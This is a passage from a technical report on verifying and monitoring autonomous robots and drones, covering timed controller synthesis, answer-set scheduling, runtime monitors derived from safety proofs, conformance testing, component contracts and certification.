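The loop behind `goto(near)` has no fixed duration, which causes trouble when something else must happen at the right moment. Hofmann describes a robot that uses a camera to grasp workpieces at a machine. The camera can disturb the machine's light barrier, so it should be off when the robot doesn't need it, but it takes four to six seconds to start. A high-level plan contains only "drive to the machine, grasp the workpiece". If the lower-level software receives the grasp action only when it is due, the robot arrives and then waits for the camera to start.

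A delivery robot that switches off its road camera on the pavement to save power would have the same problem at each kerb. The second version of the crossing rules would keep it safe, because `camera_ok(T)` would be missing, but the robot might miss the green light every time.

Hofmann keeps the plan unchanged and describes the hardware separately as a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states with clocks. The camera's states are off, starting and on, and the camera can leave "starting" only when its clock is between four and six seconds. Temporal formulas with time limits connect the hardware to the plan. One formula forbids any run in which the camera is off and the robot grasps something within the next k seconds.

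A computer can use these descriptions to build a controller that inserts the missing hardware actions into a Golog program. The robot controls when each action starts, but when it ends depends on the environment, so the controller has to work for every permitted duration. In one example, the controller starts the camera before or after the drive ends, depending on how long the drive takes, and delays the grasp until the camera has been on for long enough.

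*Controller Synthesis for Golog Programs over Finite Domains with Metric Temporal Constraints* (Hofmann and Lakemeyer, 2021) proves that, in an earlier version of this method, the controller carries out the same actions as the original program, adding only hardware actions in between, and achieves the same effects. The proof requires a fixed, finite set of objects, runs that end, and complete knowledge of the starting situation.

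In the worst case, the method's running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Hofmann therefore developed a faster alternative that handles a single finished plan. It translates the plan, the hardware and the time limits into one timed automaton, which an existing tool, UPPAAL, then searches for a path to the end. Its tests used tasks modelled on a robot competition in factory logistics.

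| Task | Method | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Camera may start once, at least 1 s before the grasp | Controller for all durations | 3 s |
| The same, at least 10 s before | Controller for all durations | 100 s |
| Camera may start repeatedly, at least 2 s before | Controller for all durations | 42 s |
| The same, at least 3 s before | Controller for all durations | 2,849 s |
| 50 plan actions, with camera and gripper | Single plan | 2.2 s |
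| The same, plus messages to four machines | Single plan | 41.7 s |
| 300 plan actions, with camera and gripper | Single plan | 53.1 s |

All of these measurements are of computing time, and no robot carried out the resulting plans. The faster method also gives up the most useful guarantee, because it lets the computer choose how long each action takes, within its limits. If a drive may take 30 to 45 seconds, the computer can pick 33 and arrange everything else around that. On a real pavement, pedestrians also affect how long a drive takes. If the drive takes 45 seconds, the rest of the plan may break a time limit, and the robot then has to plan again.

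### Schedules that depend on punctuality

When several vehicles share the same space, one vehicle's delay can endanger another. Engineers can write a constraint that two robots are never in the same place at the same moment:

```
:- at(R,X,T), at(S,X,T), R != S.
```

This constraint allows a head-on collision. If robot 1 is at A and robot 2 is at B at moment 5, and they have changed places at moment 6, they were never in the same place at any moment the program considers. In a narrow corridor, they would have met in the middle. The engineers need a second constraint against swapping places:

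```
:- at(R,X,T), at(R,Y,T+1), at(S,Y,T), at(S,X,T+1), R != S.
```

*Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (Sterlicchio, Oddi and colleagues, 2026) uses answer set programming (ASP) to schedule drones and air taxis over a city before they take off. Each aircraft follows a route through one-way lanes, where it can't overtake. The program gives it a departure time within a requested window and calculates its arrival at every waypoint from the length of each lane and a planned speed. Two constraints on these planned positions keep aircraft at least one minute apart at the waypoints and require them to leave a lane in the order they entered it. The solver, clingo, looks for the schedule with the least total delay that meets these constraints.

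Sterlicchio and colleagues scheduled between 15 and 400 flights over six hours on three invented networks, with departure windows of 5 to 15 minutes. They used a laptop with 8 GB of memory. From about 300 flights, clingo often ran out of memory or exceeded the 15-minute limit. Constraint programming, a competing method, used memory more steadily but was slower, and it already ran into difficulties at 75 flights on one network.

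With windows of only three minutes, clingo could handle far more flights on simple grids:

| Flights | 3 × 3 grid | 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.3 s | 4.4 s |
| 1,000 | 8.9 s | 17.4 s |
| 3,000 | 83 s | 165 s |
| 5,000 | 248 s | out of memory |

On the smaller grid, ten times as many flights took 110 times as long. Sterlicchio and colleagues call this growth linear, but it is closer to quadratic, as one might expect when constraints compare flights in pairs.

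The schedule is free of conflicts only if the aircraft keep to it. Suppose two drones enter a 6-kilometre lane one minute apart, both planned at 10 m/s. If a weak battery slows the first to 9 m/s, the second catches up with it 5.4 kilometres into the lane, ten minutes after the first entered. The schedule clingo computed was still correct for the planned speeds. Sterlicchio and colleagues treat scheduling as the first of three layers, followed by separation in flight with live data and by collision avoidance on board each aircraft.

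Rounding times to whole minutes can also hide a near miss. Clingo calculates with whole numbers. If a program rounds arrival times down, it records a drone that arrives at 4 minutes 59 seconds at minute 4 and another that arrives at 5 minutes 1 second at minute 5. The program calculates a gap of one minute, which meets the requirement, but the real gap is two seconds. Engineers can prevent this by calculating in seconds, which makes the problem larger, or by adding the possible rounding error to the required gap.

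Warehouse robots depend on timing in the same way. *Solving an Industrial-Scale Warehouse Delivery Problem with Answer Set Programming Modulo Difference Constraints* (Rajaratnam, Schaub and colleagues, 2023) uses ASP to compute collision-free movements for robots that complete a set of delivery jobs. A *difference constraint* limits the difference between two times, for example "robot 2 enters the aisle at least five seconds after robot 1 leaves it". A specialised part of the solver handles these constraints, so it does not have to ground the rules for every possible time. But if robot 1 is stuck in the aisle behind a fallen box and robot 2 still enters on schedule, the constraint is violated and both robots are in the aisle at once.

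Ground robots have a remedy that most aircraft lack, because they can stop and wait. The robots can keep the *order* from the schedule and ignore the clock times:

```
may_enter(S,X) :- next_after(R,S,X), has_left(R,X).
```

Robot S may enter aisle X only once robot R, the one ahead of it, has left. A delay then makes other robots late but doesn't cause a collision, as long as `has_left(R,X)` is true when S enters. If R never leaves, though, every robot behind it waits forever, so the rule replaces a safety problem with a liveness problem.

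### Things that nobody modelled

A vehicle that is on time and in full working order can also meet something its program has no record of. Golog's way of describing actions makes this easy to overlook. As Hofmann explains, the axiom for each fluent rests on the assumption that only the actions it lists can change the fluent. If the axiom for `aboard(p)` lists only loading and unloading, the program still records a parcel as aboard after a thief has taken it.

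Negation as failure has the same effect on a map. A drone's route planner might contain this rule:

```
free(X) :- on_route(X), not mapped_obstacle(X).
```

A map can be missing obstacles even if every obstacle on it is real and in the right place. If builders put up a crane after the survey, the program still treats the air there as free.

In October 2025, two of Amazon's delivery drones struck a crane in Arizona. Amazon said that it had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and that it had introduced closer visual inspections of the landscape for moving obstructions such as cranes. This remedy suggests that the failed assumption was that the drones' surroundings were still as clear as when somebody last checked them, but it doesn't explain why the drones' own sensors failed to prevent the collision.

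The proofs by Mitsch and colleagues don't depend on a map. Their model picks an arbitrary obstacle at each decision and requires the robot to keep a safe distance from it, so the result covers obstacles that nobody listed in advance, including cranes. But the robot must be able to measure its distance to every obstacle, even one that is hard to see, such as a thin cable.

In another incident in February 2025, Amazon was testing a drone's landing while a second drone flew overhead. The second drone's presence alone does not show which assumption, if any, failed. The landing drone might have mistaken the other aircraft for something else, which would be a false belief. It might have recognised the aircraft but had no suitable rule. Or air pushed down by the other drone's propellers might have disturbed it, so that an action did not have its expected effect. Each problem would need a different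 repair. Amazon had chosen to try this situation at a test site, where engineers would want to discover such problems.

In 2026, delivery robots belonging to the company Coco blocked a pavement in Chicago. The blockage alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because stationary robots may be waiting for each other, for a person to move or for help from an operator. In each case they would satisfy passive safety, because that guarantee applies only to moving robots.

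Such a blockage may not appear in a model with only one robot. Suppose each robot is 60 centimetres wide and may stop only where it leaves at least 90 centimetres for other people. On a pavement 1.8 metres wide, one robot leaves 1.2 metres and obeys the rule. If two robots stop side by side and each allows only for its own width, they leave 60 centimetres, which is too narrow for most wheelchairs. The engineers have to calculate the free width from everything on the pavement, including the company's other robots, its competitors' robots and the bins.

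Two robots that meet head-on can also block each other with a rule that looks courteous:

```
wait(R,T) :- facing(R,S,T).
```

The rule works with pedestrians, who walk round a waiting robot. If S is another robot with the same rule, both wait forever. Giving each robot a number and adding the condition `R > S` makes only one of them wait, although the other still needs room to pass.

When Mitsch and colleagues set out to prove that a robot can get past an intersection, they assumed that crossing traffic always keeps moving at some minimum speed, because an obstacle that stopped there could block the robot indefinitely. A delivery robot's engineers cannot assume this on a city pavement, where people stop to talk, lock up bicycles and queue for buses.

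## Checking the deployed machine against the model

The proof assumes that people on the pavement keep moving. Engineers can't make them do so, but they can have the robot check, as it drives, whether the people around it behave as the proof assumes. They can also compare recordings of the robot with runs of the model, generate the robot's software from the model, and see whether different methods of checking give the same result.

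### From a proof to a monitor

A runtime monitor reports or reacts when a stated condition fails. The hard part is choosing a condition strict enough to catch the robot's departures from the model, but not so strict that the monitor keeps stopping a safe robot.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the condition its monitor checks from a model that has been proved safe. The monitor checks whether the model could have produced the machine's latest set of values from the previous set. If it could, the safety proof applies to what the machine has just done.

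Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, applied this to a robot that drives straight towards an obstacle at distance d. The robot sets its speed v directly, up to a maximum V, and decides again after at most δ seconds. The model has the same form as the braking rule, with δ in place of ε for this time limit:

```
( ( ?(d ≥ δV); v := any speed from 0 to V   or   v := 0 );
  t := 0;
  { d' = -v, t' = 1   while t ≤ δ }
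)*
```

The robot travels at most δV before its next decision, so d never falls below zero. The monitor for the controller comes from the same text:

1. Take the values just before the controller runs and the values just after, and mark the later ones with a plus.
2. Write down the claim that the controller part of the model has at least one run leading from the first set to the second. Differential dynamic logic can express this as `<controller> (values = values⁺)`.
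3. Let a theorem prover replace each step of the program with arithmetic until no program is left. A choice becomes "or", for example, and a test becomes a condition.

Apart from some bookkeeping about the clock and the constants, the result is

(d ≥ δV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

With V = 25 cm/s and δ = 0.22 s, δV is 5.5 cm. At 40 cm from the obstacle, the monitor accepts any speed up to 25 cm/s, but at 5 cm, which is less than δV, it accepts only a stop. The check doesn't depend on how the controller chose the speed, so the controller can even be a neural network, as in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025).

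A second condition checks the robot's motion and surroundings:

t⁺ ≤ δ and d⁺ ≥ v(δ − t⁺).

The monitor's condition requires the controller to run again in time and the robot to have enough room to drive on until the cycle ends. Requiring the distance to be exactly d − vt⁺ would trip the monitor constantly, because real sensors are never that accurate. The looser condition is enough for the proof, but it makes the monitor poor at detecting strange events. If an obstacle jumps from 70 cm away to 30 cm between two readings, the condition still holds, because 30 cm is enough room.

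### When the monitor trips

If the controller's decision fails its check, the software discards it and uses a fallback from the model, in this case stopping. The proof covers the fallback, so the robot remains safe. If the check on the surroundings fails, the proof no longer applies, and Bohrer and colleagues' program leaves its control loop and hands over to unverified recovery code. Braking is probably still the best response, but it is not guaranteed to be safe.

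In a test of the monitor, a small robot with a laser distance sensor started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 cm/s. One controller was correct, and another made the robot accelerate to maximum speed near the obstacle. With the faulty controller, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot also followed an obstacle that moved away and stopped before reaching one that approached.

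Bohrer and colleagues proved that the monitor's guarantees still hold in machine code, where numbers have to be rounded. The compiled monitor stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, and if the bounds leave a check undecided, it treats the check as failed.

The proof assumes, however, that the sensor readings are accurate. The laser's readings could be off by 3 cm, which a safety margin covered, but the laser also detected only about 94% of obstacles. If a missed obstacle shows up as a long empty corridor, both conditions hold and the robot keeps driving.

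The monitor for a faster vehicle tripped much more often. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, had a simulated car follow a planned path to within one metre while keeping to speed limits. These are the results for the slowest of three versions of one controller, with an amateur human driver for comparison:

| Course | Average speed | Controller check failed | Motion check failed | Motion check failed, human driver |
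|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% | 48% |

The simulated car finished all three courses without a safety violation. But on the fast course, the proof applied only about a third of the time, so the lack of violations there was due more to how the car behaved than to the proof. The model was simpler than the simulator's physics, and the two differed more at higher speeds.

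The car's fallback was to brake as hard as possible. A delivery robot that does this halfway across a road satisfies passive safety, but a van may still hit it. Its engineers would need another fallback for crossing roads, such as continuing to the nearer kerb, and would have to prove that it is safe too.

A fallback also has to begin early enough. Mitsch and Platzer point out that nobody can guarantee this without a limit on how far the machine can deviate from the model, because the monitor checks only samples. A cyclist at 8 m/s covers 1.6 metres between readings taken 0.2 seconds apart.

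Monitors can check some environment assumptions directly. Mitsch and colleagues derived a monitor for their obstacle-avoiding robot that compares the measured speed of obstacles with the maximum assumed in the proof. If the proof assumes 1.5 m/s, a jogger at 3 m/s triggers the monitor. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes a similar monitor for a simulated Mars rover, which checks an assumption used in a separate proof.

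No recording can disprove a liveness assumption such as "the road is clear again and again without end". Engineers therefore have to give the monitor a deadline instead, for example that the road is clear at least once every ten minutes.

### A monitor for the crossing

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) places the monitor between the controller and the motors, with a veto. For the crossing robot, let `go(T)` mean that the motor software has received a command to drive into the road. A simple monitor is:

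```
veto(T) :- at_kerb(T), go(T), not green(T).
```

The monitor would stop the robot if a software bug sent `go(T)` when the rules had not derived `cross(T)` and the camera had correctly read a red light. It can't stop the robot at moment 3, when the light is red but the camera software reports green, because the monitor's reading comes from the same camera. The facts include `green(3)`, so the rules derive `cross(3)` and the monitor does not veto the crossing.

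Now suppose that the traffic signal also broadcasts its colour by radio, and that the robot has a receiver:

```
veto(T) :- at_kerb(T), go(T), not radio_green(T).
```

At moment 3 the broadcast reports red, so `radio_green(3)` is missing and the monitor keeps the robot at the kerb. The condition `at_kerb(T)` prevents a veto if the light changes while the robot is already on the road.

| Situation | Monitor with the camera | Monitor with the radio |
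|---|---|---|
| Red light, correctly read, but a bug sends `go(T)` | veto | veto |
| Red light that the camera software reads as green | no veto | veto |
| Red light, and camera and radio both report green | no veto | no veto |
| Green light, radio dead | no veto | veto |

In the last case, the extra safety makes the robot wait unnecessarily. An engineer might try to avoid this wait by replacing `not radio_green(T)` with `radio_red(T)`. That would repeat the mistake in the first version of the crossing program, because the monitor would receive no red signal from a dead radio and would let the robot go.

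The radio also has to be independent of the camera error it is meant to catch. It can't be affected by an illuminated advertisement that the camera software mistakes for a signal. But a junction has several signals, and if the camera software and the radio receiver use the same faulty map to decide which one belongs to the robot's crossing, both may report the wrong signal.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways monitors fail, including out-of-date information and wrong thresholds. A broadcast from five seconds ago may report a green light that has since turned red, so the receiver should supply `radio_green(T)` only from a recent message. The paper also recommends that engineers write down a deadline for responding to each monitored condition. For this monitor, the deadline is when the wheels leave the kerb.

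Monitors also need to account for measurement error. Suppose a robot needs 3.05 metres to stop and its sensor measures 3.10 metres to an obstacle, with a possible error of 20 cm. A monitor that ignores the error reports no problem, although the true distance may be only 2.90 metres. According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools for monitoring streams of sensor data ignore such errors, while simple methods that track the largest possible error tend to raise too many alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors only partly reveal their true state.

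### How closely the machine follows the model

Monitors work during a run. Engineers can also record a run afterwards and measure how far it strayed from the model, which they call testing for *conformance*. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) defines when two runs are close, using a time tolerance τ and a distance tolerance ε. For a moving robot, the definition amounts to this: for every moment t in either run there is a moment s in the other such that

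|t − s| ≤ τ, and the positions at t and s are at most ε apart.

The full definition also sets how long the test lasts and how many sudden jumps it may contain, such as a lid going from locked to unlocked. Jumps are one reason for the time tolerance. If the model unlocks the lid at 5.0 seconds and the machine unlocks it at 5.1, their lid states are opposite for a tenth of a second, even though the machine is only slightly late.

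Suppose engineers have proved that the robot in the model always stays at least 3 metres from a lamp post, and that the machine conforms with ε = 0.4 m. For any position of the machine, the model has a position within 0.4 metres of it, and that position is at least 3 metres from the post. The machine's distance from the post is therefore at least

3 − 0.4 = 2.6 metres.

To guarantee 3 metres on the street, the engineers have to prove 3.4 metres in the model. The time tolerance τ does not affect this because the lamp post does not move. An obstacle that moves at up to w metres per second, and in the same way in both runs, can travel up to wτ metres between the two moments being compared. Proving 3 metres in the model then guarantees 3 − 0.4 − wτ metres on the street. With τ = 0.2 s, this is 2.3 metres for a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s and 0.6 metres for a van at 10 m/s.

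Arrival times also become less exact. If the model reaches the far kerb after 4 seconds, the machine is within 0.4 metres of that point by 4.2 seconds, so it may still have a wheel in the road.

Engineers find τ and ε by testing. Two runs that are close for one pair of tolerances are also close for any larger pair, so a computer can search for the smallest values that fit the recordings. But those values describe only the recorded runs. If the largest deviation in 300 runs is 0.4 metres, the next run, over wet leaves, may deviate by 0.7 metres. Testers can look for larger deviations by choosing inputs that seem likely to drive the two runs furthest apart, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none.

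If the 300 runs are independent and typical of the robot's work, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of future runs will exceed the largest deviation they saw. A proof that uses ε = 0.4 m assumes that no future run will exceed that deviation.

### Generating the software from the model

When programmers write a robot's software by hand from a verified model, they can introduce mistakes that aren't in the model. A logic program avoids part of this problem because the robot runs the rules themselves. But the rules don't include the software that produces facts and drives the motors, so that software can still introduce mistakes.

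*A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2021) describes how to generate a robot's controller automatically. The group, at the Politecnico di Milano and McMaster University, works on robots that assist people in hospitals, for example by leading a patient to a room. The model is a network of *stochastic hybrid automata*, diagrams of states in which quantities such as speed and battery charge change continuously and some events are random. It includes the people, whose tiredness depends on their age and health.

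An analyst enters the floor plan, the people and the services they need. The tool UPPAAL then simulates many runs of the model and estimates the probability that the robot completes its mission within a time limit. The estimate is a range because this method, *statistical* model checking, samples the possible runs instead of covering them all. If the analyst is satisfied with the estimate, the framework translates the controller's part of the model into code for the robot software ROS. The same code can control a physical or simulated robot.

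The analyst can then compare the predicted behaviour with what happens. Lestingi and colleagues tried the framework in a three-dimensional simulator where real people interacted with a simulated robot. They expect the comparison to reveal weaknesses in the predictions, mainly because the model covers only part of what people do. For example, a patient in the model can walk, stop and get tired, but can't turn back for a forgotten phone.

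What such a comparison can show depends on the number of runs. Suppose the model predicts success in 90% to 95% of missions, and 16 out of 20 succeed. This is only weak evidence against the model, because if the true rate were 90%, 16 or fewer successes would occur about 13% of the time. But 14 or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time, so if only 14 missions succeed, the analyst should start looking for what is missing from the model.

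Generated code also depends on the translation that produced it and on the software beneath it. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes a project that generated monitors for a rover but could not prove that the monitors respected the model, because this "would require a model of ROS itself". Programmers also keep editing the code after it is generated. In *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026), a monitor compares a running robot's software with the design it came from. All 11 programs and all 11 connections in the design were present in every check. The monitor issued a warning when the researchers changed a delivery setting in the laser scanner's driver. Such a comparison covers how the parts are connected, so a scanner that sent wrong distances over the right connection would pass.

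### Three methods for one handover

In *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues checked a single task in three ways. BERT 2, a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, had to hand an object to a person it was working with.

| Method | What it used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A hand-built model with probabilities and clocks, checked with PRISM | Leaves out most physical detail |
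| Simulation | The robot's real code, with a simulated robot and person | Covers only the runs that somebody tries |
| Laboratory trials | The real robot and real people | Expensive, so there are few of them |

The three methods gave different results at first. The mistake behind such a difference may be in a model of the robot, in the formal version of a requirement or in one of the tools, so the difference alone isn't enough to tell which result is wrong. Webster and colleagues examined the models and requirements, refined them and repeated the checks until all three results agreed. They describe this process in detail for two of the requirements.

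When two checks disagree, engineers can discover that the same word means different things in each. For example, a model checker would confirm that the crossing robot never crosses on red, and so would a simulator that supplies the signal's true colour. If the robot then crossed on red in a street trial, the engineers would investigate and find that "red" meant the camera's report in one check and the actual light in another.

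Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share an origin. Webster and colleagues warn against model checking and testing the same formal model, because any mistake in it affects both. Refining models until they agree is also risky, since an engineer can do this by adjusting whichever one is inconvenient. Engineers can guard against this by holding back some laboratory trials until the refinement is finished. If the models also predict the results of those trials, their agreement is much more convincing.

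### Contracts between components

A robot's software usually consists of many components, and different methods suit different ones. Engineers might test a camera program in trials and prove properties of the crossing rules. To combine the results, *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives each component a *contract*, which states in first-order logic what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs.

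The crossing robot's contracts might be:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software | The signal is within 15 metres and no illuminated sign is nearby | It reports green only if the light is green, and it reports every vehicle within 30 metres |
| Crossing rules | If the camera reports no vehicle, there is none within 53 metres | `cross(T)` only if `green(T)` |
| Motor software | Nothing | The robot enters the road only if `cross(T)` |

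Together, the guarantees ensure that the robot never enters the road on red, as long as the camera's assumption holds. The robot enters the road only if `cross(T)` is true, `cross(T)` is true only if `green(T)` is, and `green(T)` is true only if the light is green.

The contracts for vehicles don't match. The rules require the road to be clear of vehicles for 53 metres, the distance a van covers while the robot reasons and crosses, but the camera guarantees only 30 metres. Engineers who wrote the contracts down would find this fault before any trial.

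Luckcuck and colleagues provide rules for combining contracts and a tool, VANDA, that turns each contract into a runtime monitor. They applied the method to a nuclear-store inspection rover that other people had developed. The monitors can block a component that breaks its contract or just record the violation. After an accident, that record would help show which component was at fault. But no monitor can check the camera's guarantee about the light without another source for the light's colour.

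People have to do several of the steps by hand. They simplify the diagram of components, sometimes by merging or omitting components, and choose how to verify each one. Luckcuck and colleagues do not formally connect every contract to the method used to verify its component. They also warn that contracts "still require validation against the actual requirements of the system". For example, a consistent set of contracts could omit camera failure if everybody forgot about it.

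### After an update

All this evidence concerns a particular machine in particular surroundings. When one of them changes, some of it remains valid and some does not:

| Change | What remains valid | What engineers have to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New control software behind the same monitor | The proof about the monitor | How often the monitor trips |
| New signal detector | Proofs about the rules | Error rates in street trials, reasoning time |
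| New street | Proofs about the rules and the braking | Traffic speeds, the view of the signal, the width of the road |
| New sensor | Proofs that don't use its readings | Its contract, the list of inputs, any vote it takes part in |
| Edited crossing rule | Measured sensor errors | Tests and proofs about the rules |

The first row gives a practical reason to use monitors. Bohrer and colleagues expect engineers to reuse their monitors as the control software changes, without new proofs. The update before the Pendleton crashes was like the change in the second row, since it left the rules unchanged but affected the software that supplies the facts.

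*Certification* is an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues stress that certification is a legal judgement that the system is safe enough, not a proof of safety. They object that it usually assumes a fixed list of hazards known in advance. Writing in 2018, they found that standards and regulators generally ignored autonomy.

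If the evidence came only from operation, gathering it all again after every change would be infeasible. Fisher and colleagues mention that aviation typically requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from accident-free flying alone would take about 3 billion hours. A thousand drones flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to log those hours, and any update that affected flight safety would restart the count.

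Fisher and colleagues propose that the machine itself should check whether it is still within the limits of its certificate, using a *safety model* of those limits and a *self model* of how its parts should behave. If a sensor that normally sends 20 readings a second sends only 10, the machine can detect the fault and warn its operator or stop relying on the sensor. They do not expect it to recertify itself. They also describe a harder case, in which wrong readings arrive at the right rate. The machine might still detect these if they look unlike normal data, but this check would miss a false `green(3)`, which looks the same as a true one.

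*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes certifying combinations of a use and a context, such as "parcel delivery in this suburb", and revising the list of certified combinations as evidence comes in. A system would go through laboratory testing, then closely controlled trials in difficult conditions, and then supervised operation, and it could go back a stage. The scheme is based on how the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, first for limited uses and later for broader ones. It is a proposal for regulators, not a set of rules that delivery companies already have to follow.

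The paper's example is a delivery drone that has to land on the spot if it loses its radio connection, which is dangerous if a delivery robot is underneath. Concrete and steel buildings make a lost connection more likely in a city than in a suburb. Let p be the probability of losing the connection on a flight, and suppose a robot is underneath 1% of the time. The probability of a dangerous landing is then 0.01p. If the regulator allows a dangerous landing on at most one in 10,000 flights, p must be no more than 1%.

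If p were 0.2% in the suburb and 3% in the city, both invented values, the drone could deliver only in the suburb. For the city, Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest having the drone land only on prescribed roofs. The suburb's approval would also need monitoring, because a new tower block could raise p to, say, 2%, and the drone would then exceed the limit without any change to its software.
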